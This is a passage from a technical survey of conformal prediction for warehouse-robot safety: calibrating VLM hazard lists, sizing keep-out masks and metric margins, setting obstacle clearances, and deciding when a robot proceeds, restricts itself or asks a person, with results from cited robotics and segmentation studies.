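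The chest X-ray experiment by Quach and colleagues is a close analogue. Their model wrote reports, and a report was acceptable only if an automatic labeller gave it the same result as the radiologist's report on all 14 labels. If one report in the prediction set meets this standard, the set as a whole mentions every labelled finding. Likewise, a guarantee that at least one sampled list of constraints is complete would guarantee that the union of the lists is complete.

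However, the union also contains every invented hazard, so it increases false alarms, just as accepting a report from any of several models does. A real puddle that appears in one list of ten gets the same frequency score as an invented hazard that appears in one list, so a threshold on that score keeps both or drops both.

Quach and colleagues also calibrate a way of selecting individual findings from the reports, which bounds the chance that any selected finding is false. For a robot, the same bound would limit spurious constraints but not missed hazards, since an empty list of constraints would satisfy it.

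### Building the list one question at a time

Another approach replaces one open-ended request with several smaller questions, each with few plausible answers. *ConformalNL2LTL* (Sundarsingh, Wang and colleagues, 2025) does this to translate instructions into formulas in linear temporal logic, a formal language for requirements such as "always", "eventually" and "until". At each step, a language model adds one operator, adds one basic statement (such as "the robot picks up box 1"), or ends the formula.

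The method samples ten answers per step, removes invalid ones, merges synonyms, and uses each answer's frequency as its confidence. The steps depend on one another, so the method is calibrated on whole instructions. An instruction's nonconformity score is one minus the lowest frequency that either of two models gives a correct answer at any step. If the first model's prediction set at a step has more than one answer, the method keeps only those also in the second model's set. If several remain, a person chooses.

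A correct answer that the model never samples has a frequency of 0, which gives the whole instruction a score of 1. With 200 calibration instructions and a 5% error target, the threshold is the 191st lowest score, so it reaches 1 if ten or more instructions have this problem. The prediction set should then contain every possible text, which the method can't construct. When the method is in use and the correct answer is missing from the options, the person is supposed to notice and stop the translation, which counts as a failure.

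In ten repetitions with 20 test instructions each, the success rates were 94.4%, 96.8% and 99.2% for targets of 95%, 97% and 99%. At the 99% target, 4% of the formulas needed a person's help, compared with 36.5% without the second model. The test is too small to distinguish these success rates from their targets.

These instructions already state what the robot must do, so the experiment provides little evidence about finding hazards in an image. Still, the method for ending a formula could be useful for hazard lists. If "the list is complete" is one of the possible answers at each step, calibration counts it as an error when the VLM stops before naming the floor hatch. The robot would treat the list as finished only if the prediction set contained just that answer.

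### Checklists and growing lists

Engineers can add a fixed checklist to the VLM's proposals. Wet floors, cones, forklifts and hatches then get a score in every scene, and the VLM can still propose other hazards. If the checklist had supplied the missing hazard in five of the six scenes with incomplete pools, one failure would remain and the estimate would fall to 2/101, or 2.0%, which would make a 5% total feasible. The team must confirm this on new scenes, because it chose the checklist after seeing the failures.

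A longer checklist produces more false alarms. With 30 items and a 2% false alarm rate for each, 45% of clear scenes would get at least one spurious constraint if the errors were independent. A checklist also misses hazards that nobody thought to include, and the fixed object list that Kim and colleagues used has the same limitation.

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Generalizable Approach to Safety-Aware Robotic Behavior Planning*, let the list grow as a robot arm works at a table. A small model selects rules from a store of written safety rules, and a planner uses them to propose actions. A VLM inspects the plan and, if it finds a problem, writes a corrected set of rules. If a further model approves the correction, any new rules $\Delta C_t$ join the store $C_t$:

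$$C_{t+1}=C_t\cup\Delta C_t.$$

The system also uses approved corrections to retrain the selection model and the inspector.

The system often failed to use applicable rules that were already in its store. On 150 new combinations of task and scene, with a store of 93 candidate rules, the selection model found 37% of the applicable rules on average. It chose exactly the right set in four cases (2.7%). Ranking the rules by their similarity to the task and scene description did worse, finding 24% and never choosing the exact set. With a large store, many failures to generate a rule therefore become failures to select it, although the inspector may still catch them.

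Growth did not bring steady improvement either. In a separate test that started without feedback, the system found 0% of the applicable rules in the first group of ten scenes, then 21%, 46%, 44% and 23% in the next four groups. It was tested on each group before learning from it, and the groups differed in difficulty, so the final drop doesn't prove that growth caused harm. The system has no conformal threshold, but changes like these would be a problem for one.

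If the system scores each rule separately and leaves the old scores unchanged, new rules can only add constraints. An existing bound on misses still holds, but the number of spurious constraints may rise. But if the rules' probabilities must sum to one, a new rule takes probability from the old ones. In the earlier four-label example, "wet" had a probability of 0.31 and the cutoff was 0.17. If a new label, "slippery", takes half of that 0.31, each label gets about 0.16, which is below the cutoff, and the robot imposes neither constraint.

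Retraining the selection model can also change every score, so the engineers would need to freeze the store and model for each release and recalibrate on new scenes. Reusing the old scenes would give a falsely low failure rate. For example, if they add all six missing hazards to the store, the same 100 scenes will have no generation failures, and the estimated failure rate will be 1/101, or about 1%. But if those hazards were rare, new scenes may just as often contain other rare hazards that the store lacks.

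### Admitting that something may be missing

The system can also include "none of these" in its set of answers, meaning that the truth may lie outside the pool. Azizi tested a detector that adds "none of these" when the reference answer seems to be missing. Averaged over 29 combinations of model and dataset, coverage was 92.4% when a correct "none of these" counted as a success. But the detector added "none of these" to 46% of questions, and the reference answer was missing in only 57% of those cases. A simpler rule reached 98.9% coverage by adding it to 88% of questions.

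For a robot, the corresponding label would be "there may be a hazard not on this list". This label doesn't give the hazard's location, so the safety filter has no region to enforce. If the robot stopped every time this label appeared, a rate of 46% would make it almost useless.

Azizi also trained a classifier to predict from the question alone whether the answer would be in the pool. Coverage averaged 74% on the questions it predicted would succeed, compared with 65% overall. If a share $\rho$ of these questions has no matching answer in the pool, their coverage cannot exceed $1-\rho$. A robot could use a similar classifier to flag scenes where the VLM's list is probably incomplete, but any incomplete lists it missed would still limit coverage on the remaining scenes.

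A more drastic remedy is to treat every patch of floor as unsafe unless the VLM classifies it as safe. The robot then stays off any patch the VLM omits, and the dangerous error is classifying an unsafe patch as safe. The VLM doesn't need to name the open hatch, as long as it doesn't classify it as clear, dry floor. Each patch has only two possible labels, safe and unsafe, so the correct one is always among the candidates.

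Engineers can directly calibrate the threshold that a patch's probability of "safe" must exceed before the robot may enter it. For each hazardous scene, they record the highest probability of "safe" that the VLM gives to any patch that is actually unsafe. With 99 scenes and a 5% error target, they set the threshold at the 95th smallest of these values. If the scenes are exchangeable, the threshold lets the robot enter an unsafe patch in at most 5% of new hazardous scenes, averaged over calibration sets.

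The judgment has to be specific to each patch. CORE approves "on the floor" as a whole category, so it still treats a puddle as safe if the VLM overlooks it. The calibration scenes also have to include unusual hazards such as open hatches, because the 5% guarantee doesn't hold separately for each type of hazard.

Keeping patches closed until the VLM approves them makes the robot get stuck more often. Fresh floor paint, a strip of tape or a deep shadow can keep a safe patch closed. If the VLM wrongly withholds approval from 5% of safe patches, independently, 64% of safe routes that cross 20 patches have at least one closed patch. The robot can often drive around a closed patch in a wide aisle, but in a narrow one it has to stop.

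## Sizing keep-out regions with a bound on what they miss

A keep-out region can be too small even when the VLM names the right hazard. In the aisle with the wet-floor sign, a segmentation model might mark the puddle with a set of pixels, called a mask, that leaves out some of the water. Engineers can enlarge the mask to cover the missed water, and conformal methods determine how much they must enlarge it to meet a given error rate.

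### Growing the mask

The engineers first define a family of masks $C_\lambda$ that grows with a setting $\lambda$. If the segmentation model gives each pixel a probability of being wet, $C_\lambda$ can contain every pixel whose probability is at least $1-\lambda$. They can instead use dilation, which adds a ring of pixels around the predicted mask $\lambda$ times. Dilation requires only the predicted mask, so it also works with models that return no probabilities.

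Let $Y$ be the set of pixels that are actually wet. A common loss is the share of them that the mask leaves uncovered:

$$L(\lambda)=1-\frac{|Y\cap C_\lambda|}{|Y|}.$$

Conformal risk control chooses the smallest $\lambda$ for which

$$\frac{n}{n+1}\,\hat R_n(\lambda)+\frac{B}{n+1}\;\le\;\alpha,$$

where $\hat R_n(\lambda)$ is the average loss on $n$ calibration scenes and $B$ is the largest possible loss. The second term treats the unseen scene as if it had the worst loss. If the scenes are exchangeable, the expected loss on a new one is at most $\alpha$.

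For $n=200$, $B=1$ and $\alpha=0.05$, the average calibration loss can be at most 4.5%. With only 20 scenes, the limit drops to 0.25%, so the masks have to be much larger. *Anatomically-Aware Conformal Prediction for Medical Image Segmentation with Random Walks* (Gaillochet, Desrosiers and Lombaert, 2026) reports results from calibrating on 20 images. For the right ventricle of the heart and a 5% target, lowering the pixel threshold enlarged the masks to about 20 times their original area. They covered 99.8% of the true pixels on average, compared with the required 95%. At a 10% target, which allows an average calibration loss of 5.5%, the masks were only 2.4 times their original area.

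The guarantee requires a loss that never rises as the mask grows. The loss above meets this requirement because enlarging a mask cannot uncover a wet pixel, but later processing can violate it. Suppose the software deletes any patch larger than six square metres because it is probably a reflection. Lowering the pixel threshold could join a puddle to a nearby reflection, making the combined patch larger than the limit. The software would then delete both, and the loss would rise to 1.

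### What a 5% average can hide

Suppose each of the 200 calibration scenes contains one puddle. If the masks cover 191 puddles completely and miss nine entirely, the average loss is 4.5%, which meets the 5% limit. The average is also 4.5% if every mask misses 4.5% of its puddle. For a round puddle with a radius of one metre, the missed part could be a ring around the edge just over two centimetres wide. A 5% bound on missed pixels therefore allows the masks to miss one hazard in twenty entirely.

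*Conditional Conformal Risk Adaptation* (Luo and Zhou, 2025) notes that segmentation models calibrated this way have very high miss rates on some images and almost none on others.

One remedy is to count each image as a success or a failure. Mossina and Friedrich (2025), in *Conformal Prediction for Image Segmentation Using Morphological Prediction Sets*, score each image by the number of dilations needed to cover at least a share $\tau$ of the true pixels. The usual conformal threshold then ensures that the enlarged mask covers that share in at least $1-\alpha$ of images. They compared dilation with lowering the pixel threshold on images of polyps, averaging over 36 random splits of the data:

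| Share of images | Share of true pixels | Dilations | Area after dilation | Area after lowering the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 6 | 1.3 times | 1.2 times |
| 90% | 99% | 18 | 1.8 times | 9.0 times |
| 90% | 99.9% | 23 | 2.0 times | 15.0 times |
| 95% | 90% | 41 | 3.1 times | 3.0 times |
| 95% | 99.9% | 69 | 4.8 times | 16.1 times |

Lowering the threshold makes the mask much larger when it has to cover nearly every true pixel. This is probably because the model gives a few of those pixels almost no probability, so a threshold low enough to include them also admits a lot of background. With dilation, raising the share of images that must meet the coverage target from 90% to 95% enlarges the mask more than raising the share of pixels to be covered from 90% to 99.9%, because a few badly outlined polyps determine the margin for all the others.

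### A margin in metres

For a robot, a more useful score is the distance by which the predicted region falls short. If $Y$ is now the true hazard on the floor and $\hat Y$ is the predicted region, the score is

$$d(Y,\hat Y)=\max_{y\in Y}\;\min_{z\in \hat Y}\;\|y-z\|.$$

The score is the distance from the predicted region to the hazard point farthest from it. In the earlier example, where a region with a radius of 80 centimetres is centred on a puddle with a radius of one metre, the score is 20 centimetres.

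With 200 calibration scenes and $\alpha=0.05$, the threshold is the 191st smallest score. If that score is 0.35 metres, the engineers extend every region by 0.35 metres in all directions. The enlarged regions then cover the whole hazard in at least 95% of new hazardous scenes, averaged over calibration sets. Repeated dilation only approximates an equal extension in all directions. For example, twenty dilations with a cross-shaped pattern extend a mask by 20 pixels vertically and horizontally, but by only about 14 diagonally.

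A hazard that the model doesn't detect has no predicted region, so its score is infinite. If three of the 200 scores are infinite, the margin is the seventh largest of the finite ones. If nine are infinite, the margin is the largest finite score, so one badly outlined puddle sets the margin for the whole warehouse. If ten are infinite, the margin is infinite too. No finite margin covers the undetected hazards, because dilating an empty mask leaves it empty. To cover them, the engineers have to improve the detector or make it more sensitive.

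A similar problem arises when the model finds one puddle but misses another three metres away. Enlarging the keep-out region around the first to cover the second would close the aisle. Mossina and Friedrich acknowledge that their method needs a large margin to recover distant areas, and they suggest using pixel probabilities in such cases if the model provides them.

*Conformal Prediction Sets for Instance Segmentation* (2026) criticises dilation more generally because every enlarged mask is based on a single prediction. In its comparison, adding two pixels was enough to contain the true object with 80% probability, but three of the five example masks fitted the object poorly. The paper's own method returns several different masks for the user to choose from. A robot mainly needs the region to contain the whole hazard, so a loose fit matters less, although it still reduces the floor space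 the robot can use.

### From pixels to the floor

A margin of a fixed number of pixels covers more floor the farther it is from the camera. Suppose the robot's camera is half a metre above the floor, points straight ahead and has a focal length of 600 pixels. A point on the floor at distance $Z$ metres then appears $300/Z$ pixels below the horizon. If the near edge of a puddle is two metres away, a 20-pixel margin extends the keep-out region 24 centimetres towards the robot. If the edge is ten metres away, the same margin extends it four metres. Sideways, the margin adds 7 centimetres at two metres and 33 centimetres at ten.

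The engineers should therefore project the mask onto the floor first and measure the score there. The score then includes errors in the depth reading, the camera's angle and the robot's estimate of its own position, as well as errors in the outline. But this works only if the labellers measure the true edge of the water independently, for example with a tape measure. If they outline the puddle in the image and project it with the same depth reading, the depth error affects both outlines equally and disappears from the score, so the margin would be too small.

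Depth readings also get less accurate with distance. For a stereo camera, which estimates depth from two lenses, the error grows roughly with the square of the distance, so an error of 2 centimetres at 2 metres becomes 50 centimetres at 10 metres. A single margin would be wider than necessary nearby and often too narrow far away. Setting a separate margin for each of several distance bands avoids this, but each band needs its own calibration scenes.

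*Learnable Conformal Prediction with Context-Aware Nonconformity Functions for Robotic Planning and Perception* (2025) makes a navigation benchmark more realistic by adding drift to the robot's estimated position, with a standard deviation of half a metre. If the drift is normally distributed, the error in a given direction exceeds 82 centimetres 5% of the time. A margin may have to allow for errors of this size, because a puddle stored in the map could be misplaced by that much relative to the robot even if its original outline was perfect.

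The paper also simulates a laser scanner that misses glass 18.8% of the time and obstructions that hide 57.5% of obstacles. A margin can't help with an obstacle the robot doesn't detect at all. For a puddle partly hidden by a pallet, the labels should include the hidden water, so that the score reflects what the camera couldn't see. The robot can also treat floor it hasn't seen as closed.

### Margins tested on robots

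*Perceive With Confidence* (2024) calibrates a margin for the boxes that a pre-trained perception model draws around obstacles. The robot enlarges each box by this margin before planning its path. Each calibration room has one score, the smallest enlargement that makes the boxes enclose every obstacle from every position the robot could occupy. The score covers every position because larger boxes change the robot's route, which changes what its camera sees. A margin calibrated only on views from the old route might be too small for the new one.

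Such a margin can take up a lot of space. In an aisle 2.5 metres wide with detected obstacles along both sides, a margin of 75 centimetres would leave a passage of only one metre.

In an extended version of *Perceive with Confidence*, Mei, Dixit and colleagues (2025) tested the method in indoor environments containing objects absent from both training and calibration. They report that it had significantly higher safety rates than the methods they compared it with.

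A margin can also be proportional to the obstacle's size. *Differentiable Optimization Layered Safety-Critical Control for Risk-Aware Navigation via Conformal Prediction* (2026) represents each obstacle as an ellipsoid and multiplies its axes by a calibrated factor, so that the ellipsoid contains all of the obstacle's true points at the chosen rate. A factor of 1.2 adds 20 centimetres to an ellipsoid that extends 1 metre from its centre, but only 2 centimetres to one that extends 10 centimetres. Scaling suits errors in an obstacle's estimated size. If the main error is in its position, small obstacles need as much margin as large ones.

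### Margins that vary with the scene

Some hazards need more clearance than others, even when their outlines are known exactly. A robot can pass close to a puddle, but it should stay well away from a forklift, which may move before the robot arrives. *CoSMO* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) calibrates the labels given to obstacles and uses them to set the clearance. The system compares the image features in each map cell with the features of known labels and keeps every label that is similar enough. It then uses the largest clearance that any of these labels requires. If it keeps both "pallet" and "forklift", the robot gives the object as much room as it would give a forklift.

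They tested this on 2,195 simulated episodes in homes, ending each episode if the robot entered an obstacle's clearance zone:

| Method | Reached all targets | Entered a clearance zone |
|---|---|---|
| Obstacle avoidance without clearances | 11.3% | 25.5% |
| Clearance for the most likely label | 18.4% | 13.1% |
| Largest clearance around every obstacle | 8.7% | 8.9% |
| CoSMO | 13.8% | 9.8% |

CoSMO's violation rate was 61.6% lower than that of plain obstacle avoidance, but about four fifths of this reduction came from using the vision-language features and their most likely label, without conformal calibration. Compared with putting the largest clearance around everything, CoSMO had about 20 more violations but reached all its targets in about 112 more episodes. Wang and colleagues expect enlarged obstacles to prevent fewer tasks from being completed in spacious buildings such as warehouses,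 where they are less likely to block the only route.

The system handles unfamiliar objects poorly. If no known label is similar enough, the label set is empty and the system adds no clearance. The coverage guarantee excludes this case because it applies only if the true label is in the system's dictionary. A warehouse robot should probably give the largest clearance to objects it can't name.

In 30 trials on a four-legged robot, the label sets contained the true label 90.7% of the time, while the single most likely label was right 58.1% of the time. The robot still entered a clearance zone in five trials and reached its goal in 14. The guarantee depends on the robot detecting obstacles reliably. Calibrating the labels doesn't correct errors in an obstacle's position, so the robot needs a distance margin in addition to the clearance.

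The enlargement can also depend on how confident the segmentation model is in a given image. Luo and Zhou include the most likely pixels until their probabilities add up to a calibrated share of the image's total. A fixed threshold of 0.4 misses a faint puddle whose pixels all have a probability of 0.3, but this method can include it if the rest of the image has much lower probabilities. In their tests on polyps, it kept the average miss rate within the target and made the rates more consistent across images.

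In a warehouse, where most images contain no hazard, the method could close almost all of a clear floor. Even if every pixel has a tiny probability, the mask has to include enough of them to reach the required share. To avoid this, the robot would first need a separate test for whether the image contains a hazard.

Gaillochet and colleagues instead average each pixel's probability repeatedly with those of similar-looking pixels, so the enlarged mask is more likely to follow the object's appearance than to spread evenly in all directions. At the 10% target, their masks for the right ventricle were 1.35 times the original area, compared with 2.4 times for an ordinary threshold. However, they chose the method's settings using the calibration images, which undermines the formal guarantee.

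### Shrinking a mask to limit false positives

When engineers shrink masks to limit false positives, the amount of real hazard area they lose depends on the shrinking method. In Mossina and Friedrich's tests on polyps, raising the pixel threshold kept 53% of the outlined area at a 1% tolerance, while erosion, which removes rings of pixels from the edge, kept only 27%. In one example, the shrunken mask contained only false pixels.

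Shrinking a hazard mask is dangerous, but shrinking a mask of *safe* floor makes the robot more cautious. A false positive in the safe-floor mask is unsafe floor that the robot may enter. Shrinking the mask suits a system such as CORE, which builds its safe set from approved floor.

However, engineers should not express the tolerance as a share of the floor. If the robot approves 40 square metres, a 1% tolerance allows 0.4 square metres of water, enough for a round puddle with a radius of 36 centimetres. Erosion can't remove a puddle in the middle of the approved area without removing most of the floor around it. Raising the threshold can remove the puddle and keep most of that floor if the model gave the wet pixels a lower probability of being safe than the dry ones.

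### Conditions that have no place on a map

Some unsafe conditions aren't regions of the floor. For example, a warehouse manager may want the robot to avoid any movement that makes the boxes on its tray slide towards the edge. It is easier to show a photograph of this condition than to draw a boundary around it.

*AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025) lets a user specify a constraint with an example image. A neural network converts the image and the robot's current observation into lists of numbers, and the system measures how similar the two lists are. Every state similar enough to the example belongs to the failure set, which the robot has to avoid.

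Conformal prediction sets the similarity threshold. From a calibration set of image pairs labelled as similar or not, the method uses only the similar pairs. Each pair's score is its negative similarity, and the threshold is the usual conformal quantile of these scores. If a new state is similar to the user's example, the system places it in the failure set with probability at least $1-\alpha$. This guarantee limits missed failures but not false alarms. It also requires the pairs to be exchangeable, which is doubtful if many of them share an image.

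In a simulation with a small car, Agrawal and colleagues calibrated the threshold three times, counting two images as similar if the car's positions were within 0.3, 0.4 or 0.5 metres. The car's closest approach to the forbidden position averaged 0.38, 0.48 and 0.57 metres respectively, so calibration controlled the size of the avoided region. The similarity measure also had to be trained for the task. Without this training, the mean of the filter's accuracies on safe and unsafe states fell from 94% to 76%.

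The bound does not cover the safety filter. The filter uses a learned function to predict how close the robot will come to failure even if it tries to stay safe. Agrawal and colleagues apply the calibrated threshold to this prediction and assume that the prediction's errors are small. In the simulation they set $\alpha$ to 0.5% for the 0.5-metre region, then started the car from 250 states from which it could have stayed safe. It entered the forbidden region from 7.6% of them. This is consistent with the conformal guarantee, which concerns only whether the system recognises a failure state, but it shows how much risk the learned filter can add.

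They also tested the method on a robot arm sweeping small objects across a table, using 4,000 labelled calibration images and $\alpha=0.1$. When they replayed 30 sweeps that had come close to a forbidden area, the filter kept the objects beyond the required distance more than 98% of the time. The method assumes that the user's example resembles images from the network's training data, so a photograph of sliding boxes would be of little use if the warehouse robot had never recorded its load moving.

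## Choosing between proceeding, restricting the robot and asking a person

After calibration, the warehouse robot has a set of readings of the scene that it can't rule out. If only one reading remains, the robot enforces that reading's constraint, or no constraint if the reading is "clear". If several remain, it can enforce all their constraints together or ask a person which reading is right.

### Enforcing every reading at once

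Let $\mathcal{S}_y$ be the states that are safe if reading $y$ is true. A robot that enforces every reading in the prediction set $C(X)$ stays within

$$\mathcal{S}_{\text{all}}=\bigcap_{y\in C(X)}\mathcal{S}_y.$$

If the true reading $y^*$ is in the prediction set, every state in $\mathcal{S}_{\text{all}}$ belongs to $\mathcal{S}_{y^*}$, so a robot that stays in $\mathcal{S}_{\text{all}}$ is safe however many wrong readings the prediction set contains. With coverage of at least $1-\alpha$, the constraints are too weak in at most a fraction $\alpha$ of scenes.

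If the prediction set is empty, the robot should stop and ask a person, because an empty set can't contain the correct reading. This happens, for example, when the cut-off is 0.6 and the VLM gives 0.5 to each of two readings. The robot needs a separate rule for this case because an intersection over no readings imposes no constraint.

Enforcing the constraints from every reading at once can leave the robot without a route, even when each reading alone leaves one. Suppose a strip of worn floor tape could mean that either the left or the right half of an aisle is closed. The robot could get past under either reading, but the two constraints together close the whole aisle. Constraints can also contradict each other. For example, one reading may forbid stopping because the robot is in a forklift lane, while another forbids going on because the floor ahead is coned off.

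### When a question is worth the wait

Suppose the prediction set is {wet floor, dry shiny floor}, a detour adds 40 seconds, and asking a person takes 90. The robot should take the detour, because even confirming that the floor is dry would save it only 40 seconds.

More generally, let $D$ be the cost of the detour, $Q$ the cost of the question, and $p$ the calibrated probability that the floor is wet. If the answer is "wet", the robot has to take the detour anyway, so asking costs $Q+pD$ on average. It beats the detour when

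$$Q<(1-p)\,D.$$

With $p=25\%$, the costs in seconds are:

| Detour | Question | Cost of enforcing both readings | Average cost of asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 90 | 40 | 100 |
| 40 | 20 | 40 | 30 |
| 120 | 90 | 120 | 120 |
| 300 | 90 | 300 | 165 |

Asking is therefore the better choice if someone can answer within 30 seconds or if the detour takes more than two minutes. At $p=70\%$, the detour would have to take more than five minutes for asking to be better. If there is no other route, the choice is between a 90-second wait and a failed delivery.

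Taking a second image may be less disruptive than restricting the robot or asking a person. The robot could move a metre along the edge of the keep-out region and take another image, in which a reflection would have shifted. The engineers would have to calibrate the two-image procedure as a whole, since a threshold computed from single images doesn't apply to it.

While the robot waits for an answer, it should keep enforcing every reading in the set and stay somewhere that is safe under all of them and doesn't block a forklift lane or a fire exit. It could also start the five-minute detour and turn back if the answer is "dry". Compared with waiting, this saves 90 seconds if the floor is wet and adds 90 seconds if it is dry, so it saves time on average only when $p$ is above 50%. By the time the answer arrives, the image is at least 90 seconds old, so the robot needs a new one before it enters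 the aisle in case a forklift has arrived.

### KnowNo

*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) introduced the use of conformal prediction to decide when a robot should ask a person, in a system called KnowNo. An instruction to the robot such as "place the bowl in the microwave" is ambiguous if a plastic bowl and a metal bowl are both on the counter. A language model writes four possible next steps, labelled A to D, and the software adds E, "an option not listed here". The model then chooses among the five, and the probability it gives each letter is that option's confidence score.

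If only one option passes the conformal threshold, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it shows the remaining options to a person, who picks one or, if E is correct, supplies the missing step. If the correct option isn't in the set, the person halts the robot, which counts as a failure. If the person always answers correctly, these are the only failures, so coverage of $1-\alpha$ means a task completion rate of at least $1-\alpha$. Ren and colleagues used 400 calibration scenarios and made the threshold strict enough that the guarantee holds for 99% of calibration sets. For tasks with several steps, they calibrated on whole sequences.

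In an office kitchen, with a target success rate of 85%, a mobile robot using KnowNo chose a correct plan in 87% of trials and asked for help in 67%. A simpler method, which adds options until their uncalibrated probabilities reach a chosen total, needed help in 81% of trials to reach the same success rate. A robot that never asked for help chose correctly in 62%. With KnowNo, the robot completed only 76% of the tasks, because the guarantee doesn't cover failures to physically carry out the chosen step.

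When Ren and colleagues replaced the language model with GPT-3.5, which was biased towards options D and E, planning success stayed at 87% but the help rate rose to 86%. In a multi-step food-sorting task, KnowNo planned correctly in 76% of trials, against a target of 75%. It asked for help at 58% of the steps and at least once in 92% of trials, a rate at which a warehouse robot would save its supervisor little work.

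A robot using KnowNo has to ask a person whenever two options remain, because it can't carry out two alternative actions at once. A robot choosing between constraints can often obey both, so it needs to ask only when obeying both would restrict it too much.

### Fewer needless questions

In *Introspective Planning*, Liang, Zhang and Fisac (2024) tried to reduce how often a robot asks about instructions that are already clear. They gave a language model 400 example tasks with the correct options marked and had it explain why those options were correct. For each new task, the planner adds the three most relevant explanations to its prompt.

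They tested this with GPT-4 on 200 household tasks, again with an 85% target. KnowNo asked a question on 51.3% of the unambiguous tasks, compared with 6.4% for their method. The overall help rate fell from 77.5% to 63.0%, and the share of tasks in which the prediction set contained the user's intention rose from 84.5% to 87.5%.

The same prompt did even better without conformal prediction, though this version has no guarantee. The model's list of valid options contained the user's intention 96.5% of the time, with a help rate of 67.5%. Liang and colleagues note that their conformal method assumes only one option can be right, and that their first attempt to drop this assumption gave very large prediction sets. The assumption can fail in a warehouse, where an aisle can be both wet and coned off.

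### Asking for a demonstration

KnowNo assumes that the robot has the skill to do what the person chooses. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) drops this assumption for a robot arm. A learned controller proposes ten action sequences, and a second network predicts the camera images that each would produce. A VLM describes each predicted outcome in a sentence, and the software merges duplicates and adds a "none of the above" option. Another VLM then gives each option a probability.

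The prediction set determines what the robot does:

- If it contains only one action, the robot carries it out.
- If it contains several options, the robot asks a question, rewrites the instruction to include the answer, and checks the options again.
- If it contains only "none of the above", the robot asks a person to steer it by hand and later learns from the correction.

The robot also asks a person when the prediction set contains one action and "none of the above", although no answer will help if the robot lacks the skill.

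The nonconformity score for a calibration run is

$$1-\min_i\;\min_{y\in\mathcal{Y}^*_i}P(y\mid x_i),$$

where $i$ runs over the VLM's decisions in the run, $x_i$ is the input to each decision, and $\mathcal{Y}^*_i$ contains all the correct options. Suppose "put the cup in a bin" fits two bins, to which the VLM gives 0.55 and 0.40. The score is 0.60, so a threshold at least that high keeps both bins in the set. KnowNo's version for tasks with several acceptable options uses the higher probability, which gives 0.45 and guarantees only that at least one acceptable option is in the set. For hazards, the stricter score is the right one, because the robot has to avoid all of them.

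Yuan and colleagues also change how the VLM computes its probabilities. The VLM first lists what the user might mean, gives each meaning a probability, and then judges the options under each one. Suppose the instruction is to put a block in the hole on "my dominant-hand side", and all ten proposed actions use the right-hand hole. Asked directly, the VLM gives the right-hand hole a high probability. If it first gives a 15% probability to the user being left-handed, it also gives about 15% to "none of the above". A warehouse team could similarly ask the VLM what might make the floor shine before asking whether the floor is wet.

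*When to Act, Ask, or Learn* used 80 instructions for calibration and 40 for testing, with a coverage target of 85%, in one simulated task and two on a physical arm. It reports coverage of at least 85%, but with so few cases, the standard deviation of measured coverage is about seven percentage points. The researchers wanted sets of two options for ambiguous instructions and one for the rest. According to the appendix, nearly all calibration scores for ambiguous instructions were between 0.5 and 0.7, and nearly all the others were below 0.5. The threshold must therefore have been between 0.5 and 0.7, so no set could contain more than three options. When the VLM reasoned step by step before giving probabilities, the robot asked about almost everything.

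Asking questions helped almost entirely with ambiguous instructions. Over the three tasks, the robot succeeded on 35 of 60 ambiguous instructions, compared with 23 for an uncalibrated version that never asked. On the 60 straightforward instructions, it succeeded on 43, compared with 42. Its combined success rate was 65%, well below 85%, partly because the coverage guarantee counts a justified request for help as the right decision even if the robot then fails the task. The guarantee also assumes that the predicted images and their descriptions are correct. After the robot learned from the corrections, it succeeded on 90 of 120 instructions.

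Yuan and colleagues measured human effort as the share of a run's steps in which a person intervened. This share was 5–6% with their method, 6–20% when a person watched every run and stepped in at will, and 16–27% when disagreement between several controllers triggered a request for help. They counted each question as a single step, which understates the time questions take, since a warehouse robot that waits 90 seconds for an answer loses far more than one step.

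### Errors when the robot doesn't ask

A robot that meets its overall error target can still exceed that rate when it acts without asking a person, because its errors may be concentrated in those scenes. The possible gap grows as it asks more often. With a 5% overall error rate, up to 6.25% (5/80) of its unaided decisions could be wrong if it asks in 20% of scenes, and up to 25% (5/20) if it asks in 80%.

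*Classification with Reject Option* (2025) derives the exact error rate among single-label sets for problems with two labels. A set with both labels is always right and an empty set is always wrong, so all other errors occur in single-label sets. The error rate among these sets is $(\varepsilon-e)/s$, where $\varepsilon$ is the exact overall error rate, $e$ is the share of sets that are empty and $s$ is the share that contain one label. For example, if the overall error rate is 5%, 1% of sets are empty and 80% contain one label, then 5% of the single-label sets are wrong. With more than two labels, some errors can also occur in sets with several labels, so the formula gives an upper limit.

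The effect was large in the experiment by Liang and colleagues. KnowNo's overall success rate was 84.5%, but when it was certain enough to act alone, it was overconfident or wrong 35.3% of the time, compared with 21.6% for introspective planning. Few of these mistakes were dangerous, since KnowNo chose an unsafe action in only 1.0% of all tasks and introspective planning in 1.5%. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) criticises studies that keep only single-label sets to improve accuracy and recommends selective classification instead.

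In selective classification, the model answers only when its confidence passes a cut-off, and the engineers bound the error rate among those answers. They fix the cut-off, run the system on independent labelled scenes, and count errors in the scenes where the robot would have acted alone. If they find no errors in 59 such scenes, they can be 95% confident that the error rate is below 5%. For the same guarantee, they need 93 scenes with one error and 124 with two. If the robot asks a person in 20% of scenes, they need about 74 scenes in total to get 59 where it acts alone. To compare several cut-offs on the same data, the engineers can use Learn then Test.

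*Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) describes this kind of bound and Chow's rule, which sets a fixed penalty for not answering. If asking a person delays the robot by 90 seconds and a mistake is as bad as a 4,000-second delay, the robot should act alone only when its probability of being wrong is below 90/4,000, or 2.25%. Chow's rule requires calibrated probabilities, as does the expected-cost rule for single constraints.

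Conformal methods can also guarantee coverage for selected cases. *Confidence on the Focal* (2024) does this for selection rules that depend on the data, and *Online selective conformal inference* (2025) does it for cases that arrive one at a time. If the rule is fixed in advance, the engineers can calibrate on the scenes it selects. But the sets may still contain several readings, and if the robot asks a person about those scenes, the remaining scenes are a newly selected group and the guarantee may not hold for them. The robot can avoid this by enforcing all the readings in each set instead of asking.

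*Singleton-Optimized Conformal Prediction* (2025) presents a method that produces single-label sets more often, so a robot would ask fewer questions at the same overall coverage. The method doesn't bound the error rate among single-label sets, so a team using it would still need to check separately how often the robot is wrong when it decides without asking.

### When the person is wrong

The guarantee for KnowNo depends on correct answers, which Ren and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation. If the robot asks in a share $a$ of hazardous scenes, and the person wrongly dismisses the hazard in a share $\eta$ of those, then

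$$P(\text{miss}\mid\text{hazard present})\;\le\;\alpha+a\,\eta,$$

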